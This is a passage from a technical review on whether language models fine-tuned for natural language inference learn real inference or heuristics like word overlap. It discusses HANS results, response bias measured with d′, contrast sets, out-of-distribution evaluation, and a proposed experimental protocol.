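| BERT (smaller usual version) | 110 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
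| BERT (larger version) | 340 | 85.9 | 72.0 |
| ALBERT (smaller version) | 11 | 83.1 | 66.6 |
| RoBERTa (smaller version) | 125 | 87.5 | 73.1 |
| RoBERTa (larger version) | 355 | 90.3 | 80.0 |

Between BERT-tiny and BERT-medium, accuracy rises by 15 points on MNLI but by only one point on HANS. The large gain on HANS comes only between BERT-base and BERT-large. Parameter count is a poor predictor of performance across model families. ALBERT reuses the same weights in every layer, so it has few parameters for the amount of computation it does, and it outperforms a BERT model with ten times as many. RoBERTa-base does slightly better than the larger BERT-large, which suggests that RoBERTa's pre-training makes the difference.

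The fine-tuning program mattered almost as much as size. With their own code, Bhargava and colleagues got an average of 69% on HANS from the smaller BERT over 16 runs, compared with 54% from a standard library, though the MNLI scores were nearly the same. A comparison between models from different papers can easily be off by 15 points.

Three of their five remedies failed:

- Processing the premise and hypothesis separately, so that the model can't match words between them at an early stage, gave 51–53% on HANS.
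- Removing from BERT's output whatever a simple word-based model could also compute gave 51%, and accuracy on MNLI collapsed to 56%.
- Freezing the pre-trained weights and training small added layers (adapters) gave 57% for the larger BERT and 76% for the larger RoBERTa, both below ordinary fine-tuning.

Besides increasing model size, selecting the training data partly worked. The larger RoBERTa did well on both tests after training on about a quarter of MNLI, chosen to include many hard examples. Adding another 13% of the data undid the gain on HANS, and no such selection worked for BERT.

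Overall HANS scores do not show which answers changed, so Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, scored entailments and non-entailments separately. They used only the lexical overlap part of HANS, fine-tuned each model six times and reported the median. The last column is the average of the two HANS scores.

| | Passes through MNLI | MNLI | Entailments | Non-entailments | Average |
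|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (smaller) | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50.5 |
| BERT (smaller) | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT (larger) | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 59.4 |
| BERT (larger) | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa (smaller) | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa (smaller) | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa (larger) | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa (larger) | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96.0 |

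Accuracy on the non-entailments rises from 3.6% to 92.4% between the first row and the last, while accuracy on MNLI rises by less than six points. Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on overlap by subtracting the non-entailment score from the entailment score. With longer training, this difference fell from 93.7 to 18.5 for the smaller BERT, but its average score barely changed and stayed close to chance. The model predicted "entailment" less often but had not learned to tell the two kinds of pair apart. The larger BERT and both RoBERTas did learn to do so.

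The two BERTs were pre-trained on the same text, so the difference between them is good evidence that size affects performance. The smaller RoBERTa outperformed the larger BERT after six passes, which is equally good evidence that other factors matter too.

Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from rare cases, and that this ability comes from pre-training. They ranked 3,000 new sentences by the probability a group of language models assigned them, then measured how well BERT and RoBERTa predicted the words. On the probable sentences, the larger versions had 4–8% lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. On the improbable ones, their perplexity was 15–33% lower. The explanation is plausible because MNLI's counterexamples are also rare, but the evidence comes from two pairs of models.

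RoBERTa's 96% on the overlap part of HANS doesn't mean that it has solved the whole benchmark. Bhargava and colleagues' 80% covers all three heuristics. If their RoBERTa did equally well on the overlap part, it must have averaged about 72% on the other two, and so got fewer than half of the non-entailments in those parts right. Larger models also did little better on longer sentences with rearranged words. On the misleading question pairs in PAWS, the best model that Bandel and colleagues tested was right 42% of the time.

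### Fine-tuning and prompting the same model

Large language models can also do NLI without fine-tuning. One method is in-context learning, where the user puts a few labelled examples in the prompt and the model's weights don't change. Several studies concluded that in-context learning generalises better than fine-tuning, but they mostly compared very large prompted models, such as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, to a fine-tuned RoBERTa with about 350 million parameters.

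Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) removed that difference in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. They used seven OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all pre-trained on the same text. They gave each model 16 labelled examples, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, and then tested it on the overlap part of HANS. They repeated this with ten sets of examples.

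With examples from MNLI, fine-tuning scored nine points higher than prompting for the model with 6.7 billion parameters and eight points higher for the one with 13 billion. The two methods scored the same at 30 billion. Results with examples from RTE, an older entailment dataset, were similar. The smallest models did badly on HANS with either method.

Both prompting and fine-tuning were unreliable. When prompted with MNLI examples, the largest model did well on HANS with only four of the ten sets of examples. Fine-tuned models' performance on HANS depended heavily on when training stopped, and choosing the stopping point by MNLI accuracy worked only for the largest models. Fifty HANS examples were enough to choose a good stopping point, but this method uses information about the test.

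Training on up to 128 examples improved HANS scores for the larger models but not for the smallest. The drop that Utama and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned RoBERTa on a small sample of MNLI may therefore depend partly on the model's size. Fine-tuning doesn't by itself destroy a model's ability to generalise.

### Recent models fine-tuned on MNLI

In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two language models on a small part of MNLI. The table compares them with the BERT that Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned in the same year. That BERT correctly classified 9.5% of the non-entailment examples based on word overlap, 1.4% of those based on unbroken runs of words and 5.3% of those based on grammatical units.

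| | HANS entailments | HANS non-entailments | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (smaller version) | about 99 | about 5 | 52.4 |
| LLaMA 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 99.9 | 39.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 99.2 | 45.1 | 72.2 |

LLaMA and Qwen scored 92.0% and 92.8% on MNLI. These figures may not be comparable with others, because Gao and colleagues merged the neutral and contradiction labels for HANS and may have done the same for MNLI. On HANS, both models do far better than BERT but still get most non-entailments wrong, and nearly all their errors are in the direction the heuristics predict.

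Both also score below the larger RoBERTa's 80%, despite having about twenty times as many parameters. This is weak evidence that size has stopped helping, because a small part of MNLI contains few counterexamples, and Gao and colleagues trained small sets of added weights instead of the whole network. Bhargava and colleagues found that adapters, which are similar, did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

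Gao and colleagues also tried telling the model in words which rule to learn. During training, each example appears alone, after a correct description of how to do the task, and after a misleading one. The loss is

L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

where L₀, L₊ and L₋ are the losses on the correct label in those three cases, and λ and γ set the strength of the last two. Training therefore makes the correct label more likely after the good description and less likely after the misleading one. Without any description at test time, accuracy on the non-entailments rose to 47.5% for LLaMA and 50.3% for Qwen.

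An artificial task in the same paper shows why a description might help. In all 200 training examples, the answer was both the first number plus two and the second number minus two. After ordinary fine-tuning, LLaMA's answers fit the first rule in 65.3% of test cases and the second in 34.7%. An ambiguous dataset doesn't determine which rule a model learns, even when the model has eight billion parameters.

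Small recent models do little better than the original BERT. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (Kannangara and Dutta, 2026) studied distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's probabilities. With the standard method, a DeBERTa model with 71 million parameters scored 82.0% on MNLI and 52.3% on HANS, and a Qwen model with about 500 million scored 81.9% and 51.7%. The paper doesn't report separate scores for entailments and non-entailments, but the HANS results are what we would expect from models that nearly always answer "entailment" on that test.

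The paper's own method adds paraphrases of the training examples and gives more weight to examples on which the larger model's answer stays the same after paraphrasing. It raised the HANS scores to 61.5% and 55.0%. With this method, increasing the number of examples from 5,000 to 50,000 raised the HANS score from 52.0% to 68.2% for DeBERTa and from 53.2% to 66.2% for Qwen, while both gained only about four points on MNLI.

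### Believing the hypothesis already

Large models can also learn shortcuts during pre-training. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA (65 billion parameters), GPT-3.5, and Google's PaLM (540 billion). They took premise-hypothesis pairs such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas", and replaced the premise with one that doesn't support the hypothesis, such as "George Bush resided in Texas". They also asked each model separately whether the hypothesis was true.

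The models were about twice as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when they also labeled the hypothesis true on its own (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias. About a tenth of the replacement premises happened to entail the hypothesis, which adds some noise but is unlikely to explain the doubling.

On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on ordinary pairs where the bias gives the right answer and 10.8 on those where it gives the wrong one. PaLM scored 79.1 and 31.5. Replacing the names with labels such as "location X" narrowed PaLM's gap, with scores of 58.1 and 46.6, so the names seem to help models recall the facts. Telling the models to ignore their prior knowledge changed little. The bias was weaker on RTE, where PaLM scored 87.1 and 83.4.

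*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that attestation bias comes from pre-training, whereas a hypothesis-only classifier, which similarly ignores the premise, learns its cues from labelled NLI examples. Cleaning up an NLI dataset therefore won't remove attestation bias.

McKenna and colleagues found a second bias, towards "entailment" when the verb phrase in the premise is rarer than the one in the hypothesis. This often gives the right answer, because specific words tend to be rarer than the general ones they entail, as with "sprinting" and "running". Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found the same pattern in NLI datasets, and found that fine-tuning on these datasets made language models rely on it significantly more. Large models can evidently still learn shortcuts from NLI data,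 even as training on it improves their scores.

### Fine-tuning that removes a bias

Fine-tuning had the opposite effect in Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi's *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (2024). They gave models the premises of a syllogism and nine possible answers, including "nothing follows". Of the 64 possible patterns of premises, 27 have a valid conclusion. People choose correctly about 45% of the time for those patterns and 41% for the rest.

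Without training on the task, models rarely answered "nothing follows". The best, a LLaMA 3 with 70 billion parameters, correctly answered 32.5% of the patterns that had no valid conclusion. Many models also did worse when the valid conclusion was false in the real world, as people do. A smaller LLaMA 3's answers were consistent with choosing a conclusion whose "all", "some" or "no" matches the premises. Gubelmann and colleagues noticed a similar cue in models trained on MNLI.

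Five solved examples in the prompt didn't help LLaMA recognise when no conclusion follows from a syllogism's premises, even when all five had the same pattern as the question. But fine-tuning did help LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters and Pythia with 1.4 billion. The training syllogisms were made of nonsense words, so the models couldn't rely on knowledge of the world. Both then scored close to 100% on syllogisms with real words, whether or not a conclusion followed, and no longer favoured believable conclusions.

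The training covered all 64 patterns, so the models could have memorised an answer for each. Their accuracy fell on syllogisms with three or four premises but stayed well above what they achieved with examples in the prompt, which makes it less likely that memorisation fully explains the results. Whether fine-tuning teaches or removes a shortcut therefore depends largely on whether the shortcut works on the training data.

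### A sceptical survey and computer-checked proofs

Lappin concludes from a survey published in June 2026 that language models rely mainly on recognising patterns and are poor at reasoning across domains. His most recent evidence on NLI is the 2024 study of sentence pairs from computer science journals, in which a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 77.2, people without expertise 79.8 and experts 89.3. The best large language model tested, Llama-2, scored 51.8.

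This is weak evidence about language models in general. RoBERTa came within three points of the non-experts. Llama-2 was already old by 2026, and it was given at most a few examples in its prompt, while RoBERTa was given a whole training set. Newer models also do much better on unfamiliar pairs. The large models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested labelled nearly all of the new cue-free pairs correctly.

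Lappin's section on grammar shows how differences in prompting can complicate such comparisons. In a 2022 study, versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa did worse than chance at matching verbs to subjects in sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". Andrew Lampinen later pointed out that people in such experiments get instructions, while the models had none. A model with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people when its prompt included two examples. The newer model was also larger, so the examples may not account for all of the improvement.

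Lappin's evidence on harder reasoning comes mostly from planning problems, where GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 quickly lost accuracy as the problems grew. The systems of late 2026 can sustain far longer chains of reasoning and produce computer-checked mathematical proofs. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. In *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), Live Science reported that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and it shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

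A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a heuristic that is right 95% of the time won't produce a long proof that passes. An accepted proof therefore shows that systems built on transformers can produce valid inferences, including long and original ones. It doesn't show that a model reasons correctly every time, because the system may have made many failed attempts first.

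The ability to write these proofs doesn't settle what a model learns from fine-tuning on SNLI or MNLI. The systems that write them have had far more training than BERT, of very different kinds, and none of the HANS scores above comes from one of them. A model that can prove a theorem may also still use a cue when the cue is enough to label a sentence pair.

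## Which tests would separate inference from shortcuts

A test can distinguish two rules only on items where they give different answers. If the rules disagree on 3% of a test, the accuracy of two models that follow them can differ by at most three percentage points. A model could misjudge all 261 of the counterexamples McCoy and colleagues counted in MNLI's training set and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy on that set.

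*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) sets three conditions for an experiment meant to decide between explanations. It should change only one proposed cause at a time, include a matched control, and make clear in advance which result would support one explanation and count against another. NLI studies often fail to meet the last condition. For example, a low score on HANS's non-entailments counts against learned inference, but it doesn't show what the model learned instead. Either the overlap heuristic or a strong preference for answering "entailment" would produce a low score, and a model with that preference may still be partly able to tell entailments from non-entailments.

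### What four kinds of model would do

The table gives the results we would expect from four kinds of model. Matched items are entailed and non-entailed pairs with the same vocabulary, length and word overlap.

| Test | Pure overlap heuristic | Inference with a bias towards "entailment" | Several shortcuts combined | Learned inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched items with complete overlap | "Entailment" equally often for both kinds | "Entailment" too often for non-entailed items, but more often still for entailed ones | Right on some constructions, wrong on others | Right on both kinds |
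| Minimal edits that change the label but not the overlap | Same answer, same probability | "Entailment" becomes less probable but often remains the answer | The answer changes only if the edit changes a cue | The answer changes |
| Fresh items from the same source | Same score | Same score | Same score | Same score |
| A new sampling method | Still no difference between the two kinds | Still tells them apart, with the same bias | The score falls where cues become less reliable | Same score |
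| Internal interventions on who did what to whom | No effect | The probability shifts as the rule predicts, but the answer may not | The predicted effect in some constructions only | The answer changes as the rule predicts |

*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) built the kind of model described in the first column, a classifier trained on overlap features alone. It recognised none of the non-entailments in HANS.

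*Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) sorted SNLI pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise. Ordinary fine-tuned models favoured "entailment" only when the overlap was complete. When it was below 20%, BERT got 96.7% of the non-entailments right but only 55.5% of the entailments. These results would fit two shortcuts, predicting entailment when overlap is complete and non-entailment when it is very low. The low-overlap result could also mean that entailments with few shared words are harder, since they often depend on knowledge of the world.

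Edits can also remove a cue and keep the label, as Ravuru and Srivastava's do. They first looked at pairs where a cue is present but the label disagrees with it, and checked whether the classifier predicted the label the cue suggests unusually often. Such pairs may differ from others in more than the cue, so Ravuru and Srivastava based their conclusions on the edits. The method doesn't find shortcuts everywhere. When they applied it to film reviews, they found none among the 13 patterns of sentiment words they could test.

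Fresh items don't separate any of the four models in the table. They can show whether a model remembers particular answers, but a shortcut works just as well on new items from the same source. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, for example, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) studied CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. In many of its questions about whether a treatment makes an outcome more likely, comparing the first two probabilities gives the answer, whatever the causal structure. A simple classifier that used only surface features got 87% of new questions right.

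Clarke and colleagues deleted the causal structure and background conditions from CLadder's questions, which have no definite answer without them. Five leading language models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Models with high CLadder scores also did no better than chance on CounterBench, a similar benchmark from another source. The researchers can't show that the commercial models learned CLadder's patterns in training, but the results are hard to explain if the models were working through the causal structure.

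### Sensitivity and response bias

Psychologists have a standard way of separating the ability to tell two things apart from a preference for one answer. Signal detection theory assumes that each item gives the judge some amount of evidence, and that the judge says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence for the two kinds of item, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas:

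d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

For NLI, H is the share of entailed items that the model labels "entailment", and F is the share of non-entailed items that it gives the same label. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

Suppose a model answers "entailment" on 99% of entailed items and 60% of non-entailed ones. Its accuracy on the non-entailed items is 40%, worse than guessing. But its d′ is 2.33 − 0.25, or about 2.1, so it separates the two kinds of item fairly well, and the low accuracy comes from a threshold that is far too low, with c at about −1.3. A pure heuristic that answers "entailment" on 99% of both kinds has a d′ of 0.

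To see what the biased model could do with a neutral threshold, we can use the formula that *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) applies to memory tests:

H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. Setting c to 0 gives 85% accuracy on both kinds of item. No threshold would help the pure heuristic, because it uses no evidence.

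Sensitivity (d′) measures the difference that Bandel and colleagues found between the two sizes of BERT. After six passes through MNLI instead of one, the smaller BERT's d′ on the overlap part of HANS was almost unchanged (0.13 and 0.14), so only its threshold had moved. The larger BERT's d′ rose from about 0.75 to 1.4.

A change in response bias can also look like successful debiasing. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports a training method that gives less weight to examples a shortcut model already gets right. It raised accuracy on the non-entailments by 17 to 30 points, depending on the heuristic. But accuracy on the entailments fell, and d′ fell from 1.5 to 1.3, 1.8 to 1.6 and 1.3 to 0.9 for the three heuristics. In an extreme case, Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions in BERT's vectors that encode known shortcuts. Average accuracy on the non-entailments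 rose from 5% to 40%, but d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.3.

Newer models can have the opposite bias. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested Gemma4-8B, a general language model from Google, on 300 HANS items with three answer formats.

| Gemma4-8B's answer format | Entailments right (%) | Non-entailments right (%) | Overall (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
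| One word | 69.3 | 92.7 | 81.0 | 2.0 |
| Structured response with a rationale | 43.3 | 98.7 | 71.0 | 2.0 |
| Reasoning first | 87.3 | 96.0 | 91.7 | 2.9 |

The ten-point gap between the first two formats comes almost entirely from bias, since their sensitivity (d′) is nearly the same. But reasoning first improved sensitivity. Gemma tends to reject entailments, so a test with only non-entailments would have made the structured format look best.

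Some of a model's apparent caution may be a bias toward a particular word. Dong and colleagues asked language models whether it was wise to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a dry room, and then reversed the question by asking whether it was a mistake. In four of the 16 models, the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a bias toward the word "no". Reversed questions are therefore a useful control when prompting a model for a yes-or-no answer about entailment.

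When a share is close to 0% or 100%, d′ becomes imprecise. In the worked example, raising the 99% to 99.9% would increase d′ from 2.1 to 2.8. A share of exactly 100% would make d′ infinite, so researchers usually replace 100% with (n − 0.5)/n and 0% with 0.5/n, where n is the number of items. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) makes this correction for people judging whether an image shows a hazard. Researchers should therefore report both raw shares alongside d′.

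### High sensitivity without inference

Sensitivity measures how well a model separates two sets of items, but the model can use any cue that differs between the sets. The next table shows this with four premises that each contain every word of the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The word-order rule gives "entailment" if the two people appear in the same order in both sentences. The mixed rule does the same for active premises but gives "non-entailment" for every passive one.

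| Premise | Entailed? | Overlap rule | Word-order rule | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actor paid the judge on Friday. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The judge paid the actor on Friday. | No | Yes | No | No |
| The judge was paid by the actor on Friday. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The actor was paid by the judge on Friday. | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Items right | | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

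The overlap and word-order rules both have a d′ of 0. The mixed rule answers "yes" to half of the entailed items and to none of the others. With 1,000 items of each kind, its d′ is about 3.3, higher than that of the biased model in the worked example, even though the rule cannot interpret passives.

Delaunay's results include a similar case. Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that returns probabilities instead of text, correctly classified all 150 entailments. It also correctly classified 57 of the 64 non-entailments involving word overlap or unbroken runs of words, but only 14 of the 86 involving complete grammatical units. Its overall d′, with the usual correction, is about 2.6, which is higher than Gemma's for one-word answers. Researchers should calculate d′ separately for each construction, because the overall figure hides Laya's almost complete failure on one of them.

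Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that a bias towards one answer can't produce a negative d′, because it affects both kinds of item alike. A model with a negative d′ must be ordering the evidence the wrong way round. The BERT that Min and colleagues trained on swapped sentences had a d′ of about −0.7 on passives, as we would expect if it partly followed the word-order rule.

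Low sensitivity does not prove that a model lacks the information. Laubrock asked language models whether statements, including negated ones, were true. Probes could detect almost perfectly from every model's internal vectors whether a statement was true, but several models didn't use this information in their answers until after further training.

### Contrast sets

The four premises above form a small contrast set, a group of very similar items with different correct answers. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that a dataset's creators write such sets for its test items. They make small changes to an item that usually change its label but keep its cues. When the label changes, a cue that predicted the original label now predicts the wrong one. The creators make these changes without using a model, so the set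 isn't aimed at one model's mistakes.

Gardner and colleagues count a set as correct only if the model gets every item in it right, including the original. This is much stricter than scoring items separately. A model that ignores the edits gets one item right in every matched pair, so it scores 50% on items but 0% on pairs. Random guessing between two answers gets 25% of pairs right, and about 6% of sets of four. The mixed rule gets 75% of the items in the table right and none of the sets.

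They built contrast sets for ten datasets, though not for SNLI or MNLI. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of them.

| Dataset | Model | Original test | Edited items | Whole sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Perspectrum (does a statement support a claim?) | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
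| NLVR2 (sentences about two photographs) | LXMERT | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |

The edited items were not much harder for people. Researchers who had not written them scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, and the scores for Perspectrum were 91.5% and 90.3%. On two other datasets, people's scores fell by three and seven points, while the models' scores fell by about 15.

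Whole-set scores depend on set size, so we can't compare them directly between datasets. BoolQ's sets contain nearly six items on average. If RoBERTa's mistakes fell at random, it would get only about 17% of those sets entirely right. It actually gets 59% entirely right, so its mistakes are concentrated in fewer sets.

Scoring whole sets also penalises bias. The model in the worked example, with 99% and 40% accuracy, can get at most 40% of matched pairs right, even though its sensitivity is high. Dong and colleagues separate bias from insensitivity by comparing the probabilities of "yes" within each pair. A model that responds to the change in the situation but answers "yes" too often still gives "yes" a higher probability on the item where it is correct. If the assumptions behind d′ hold and the evidence for the two items is independent, the model in the worked example would rank 93% of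 pairs correctly, and the pure heuristic 50%.

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast set can show that a model has the wrong rule but can't confirm that the model has the right one. Nobody can write every possible edit, so some other shortcut may fit all the items in the set.

### Do out-of-distribution scores mean what researchers take them to mean?

Many studies use a single out-of-distribution test, often HANS, to judge how well a model generalises. A good score on that test is more useful if it predicts good scores on others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven OPT and OLMo 2 models, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, on small samples of MNLI or SNLI. During training, they repeatedly tested each model on seven other inference datasets, including HANS, ANLI and PAWS.

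Scores on different tests tend to rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues predicted each out-of-distribution score from the in-distribution score at the same point in training, and kept the difference:

eₜ = sₜ(out) − f( sₜ(in) )

Here sₜ is a score at point t in training, and f is the prediction fitted for that dataset. If success on HANS predicts success on PAWS, a model that does better than predicted on one should also do better than predicted on the other, so the eₜ values for the two datasets should be positively correlated.

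They found no consistent pattern in the correlations between tests. Scores on the same two tests could be strongly positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and neither larger models nor a different training set made the results more regular. The ranking of models by final score also depends on the test. After training on 128 SNLI examples, the largest OPT scored 86.0% on MNLI and the largest OLMo 2 scored 84.1%. OPT was 16 points ahead on SciTail, a set of science questions, but eight points behind on HANS and 20 points behind on PAWS, where OPT did no better than guessing.

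This is a good reason not to rely on one test, but weaker evidence that the tests measure unrelated abilities. The correlations were calculated across different points in the same training runs, with only three runs for each model. Many of the HANS scores were between 50% and 60%, where small changes may be noise or a shift in bias. Training on all of MNLI could produce a clearer pattern.

Another assumption is that out-of-distribution tests reveal shortcuts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined it in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, using models trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset for answering questions by finding the answer in a passage. They ranked the models by accuracy on five other datasets, and separately by reliance on five known shortcuts. To measure reliance on a shortcut, they split SQuAD's test questions into those the shortcut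 could solve and those it couldn't, and calculated how much accuracy fell on the second group.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 if they agree on half.

| Models ranked by accuracy on | τ with the ranking by shortcut reliance |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 |
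| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

A τ of 0.81 means the rankings order about nine in ten pairs of models the same way, while 0.09 is barely better than ordering the models at random. Two of the five out-of-distribution tests were therefore far less informative about shortcuts than SQuAD. Choosing the top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean choosing one that relied on shortcuts 23% more than the best alternative.

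One likely reason is that datasets share shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa on TriviaQA or SearchQA instead of SQuAD, it relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much. A model can therefore do well on a supposedly different test by using a shortcut from its training data. But shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA was also the best test for revealing shortcuts. The study also covers only known shortcuts, and questions that a shortcut can't solve may be harder for other reasons.

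MNLI's mismatched test set draws its text from different sources than the training set, but the two sets share shortcuts. A different source of text does not guarantee that the rival rules will predict different labels, so researchers have to check this for each rule.

### A protocol for one claim

Researchers could use the following procedure to test whether fine-tuning on MNLI teaches the larger RoBERTa to work out who did what to whom. They would write down every choice before testing the model.

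1. State the claim. After ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI, the model's answers depend on who performed the action and who was affected by it.
2. Name the domain. It could cover simple active and passive sentences about two people, with and without a phrase such as "near the lawyer". Verbs like "met", which work in both directions, don't belong in it.
3. List the rival rules and write each one as a short program. The list should include word overlap, word order, rejecting all passives and combinations of these. Run the programs on the test items. If any of them gets many whole sets right, the items can't separate that rule from inference.
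4. Fine-tune at least 20 times with different random seeds. If runs vary as much as BERT's did on subject–object swaps, the average will have a standard error of about four points. Choose when to stop training by accuracy on MNLI, not on the new test.
5. Write about 500 sets of four sentences like those above, using many different verbs and sentence patterns. Each person should appear equally often in each role. Make a second collection by editing sentences from newly published text, so that the items don't all come from one generator. Ask people to label both collections without seeing the intended answers.
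6. For each construction, report accuracy on entailed and non-entailed items, d′, the share of matched pairs that the model ranks correctly, and the share of whole sets that it gets right. Then adjust the threshold on separate items and score the sets again. If the model does well, swap the internal vectors that seem to encode the roles, and check whether the answers change as predicted.
7. Compare the results with the outcomes in the table.

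| Reading | Result that would refute it in this domain |
|---|---|
| Pure overlap heuristic | The model ranks clearly more than half of the matched pairs correctly |
| Inference with a bias towards "entailment" | After the threshold is adjusted, accuracy on entailed or non-entailed items is still close to 50% |
| A listed combination of shortcuts | In both collections, the model gets most whole sets right where that combination gets none right |
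| Learned inference | In at least one construction that people handle well, the model ranks no more than half of the pairs correctly |

Researchers should apply the table to each run separately, since models from different runs may learn different rules, which an average can hide. If 12 of the 20 runs pass and eight fail, fine-tuning on MNLI sometimes teaches this kind of inference, but not reliably. That result would refute both the claim that such training teaches only shortcuts and the claim that it is enough to teach a model who did what to whom.
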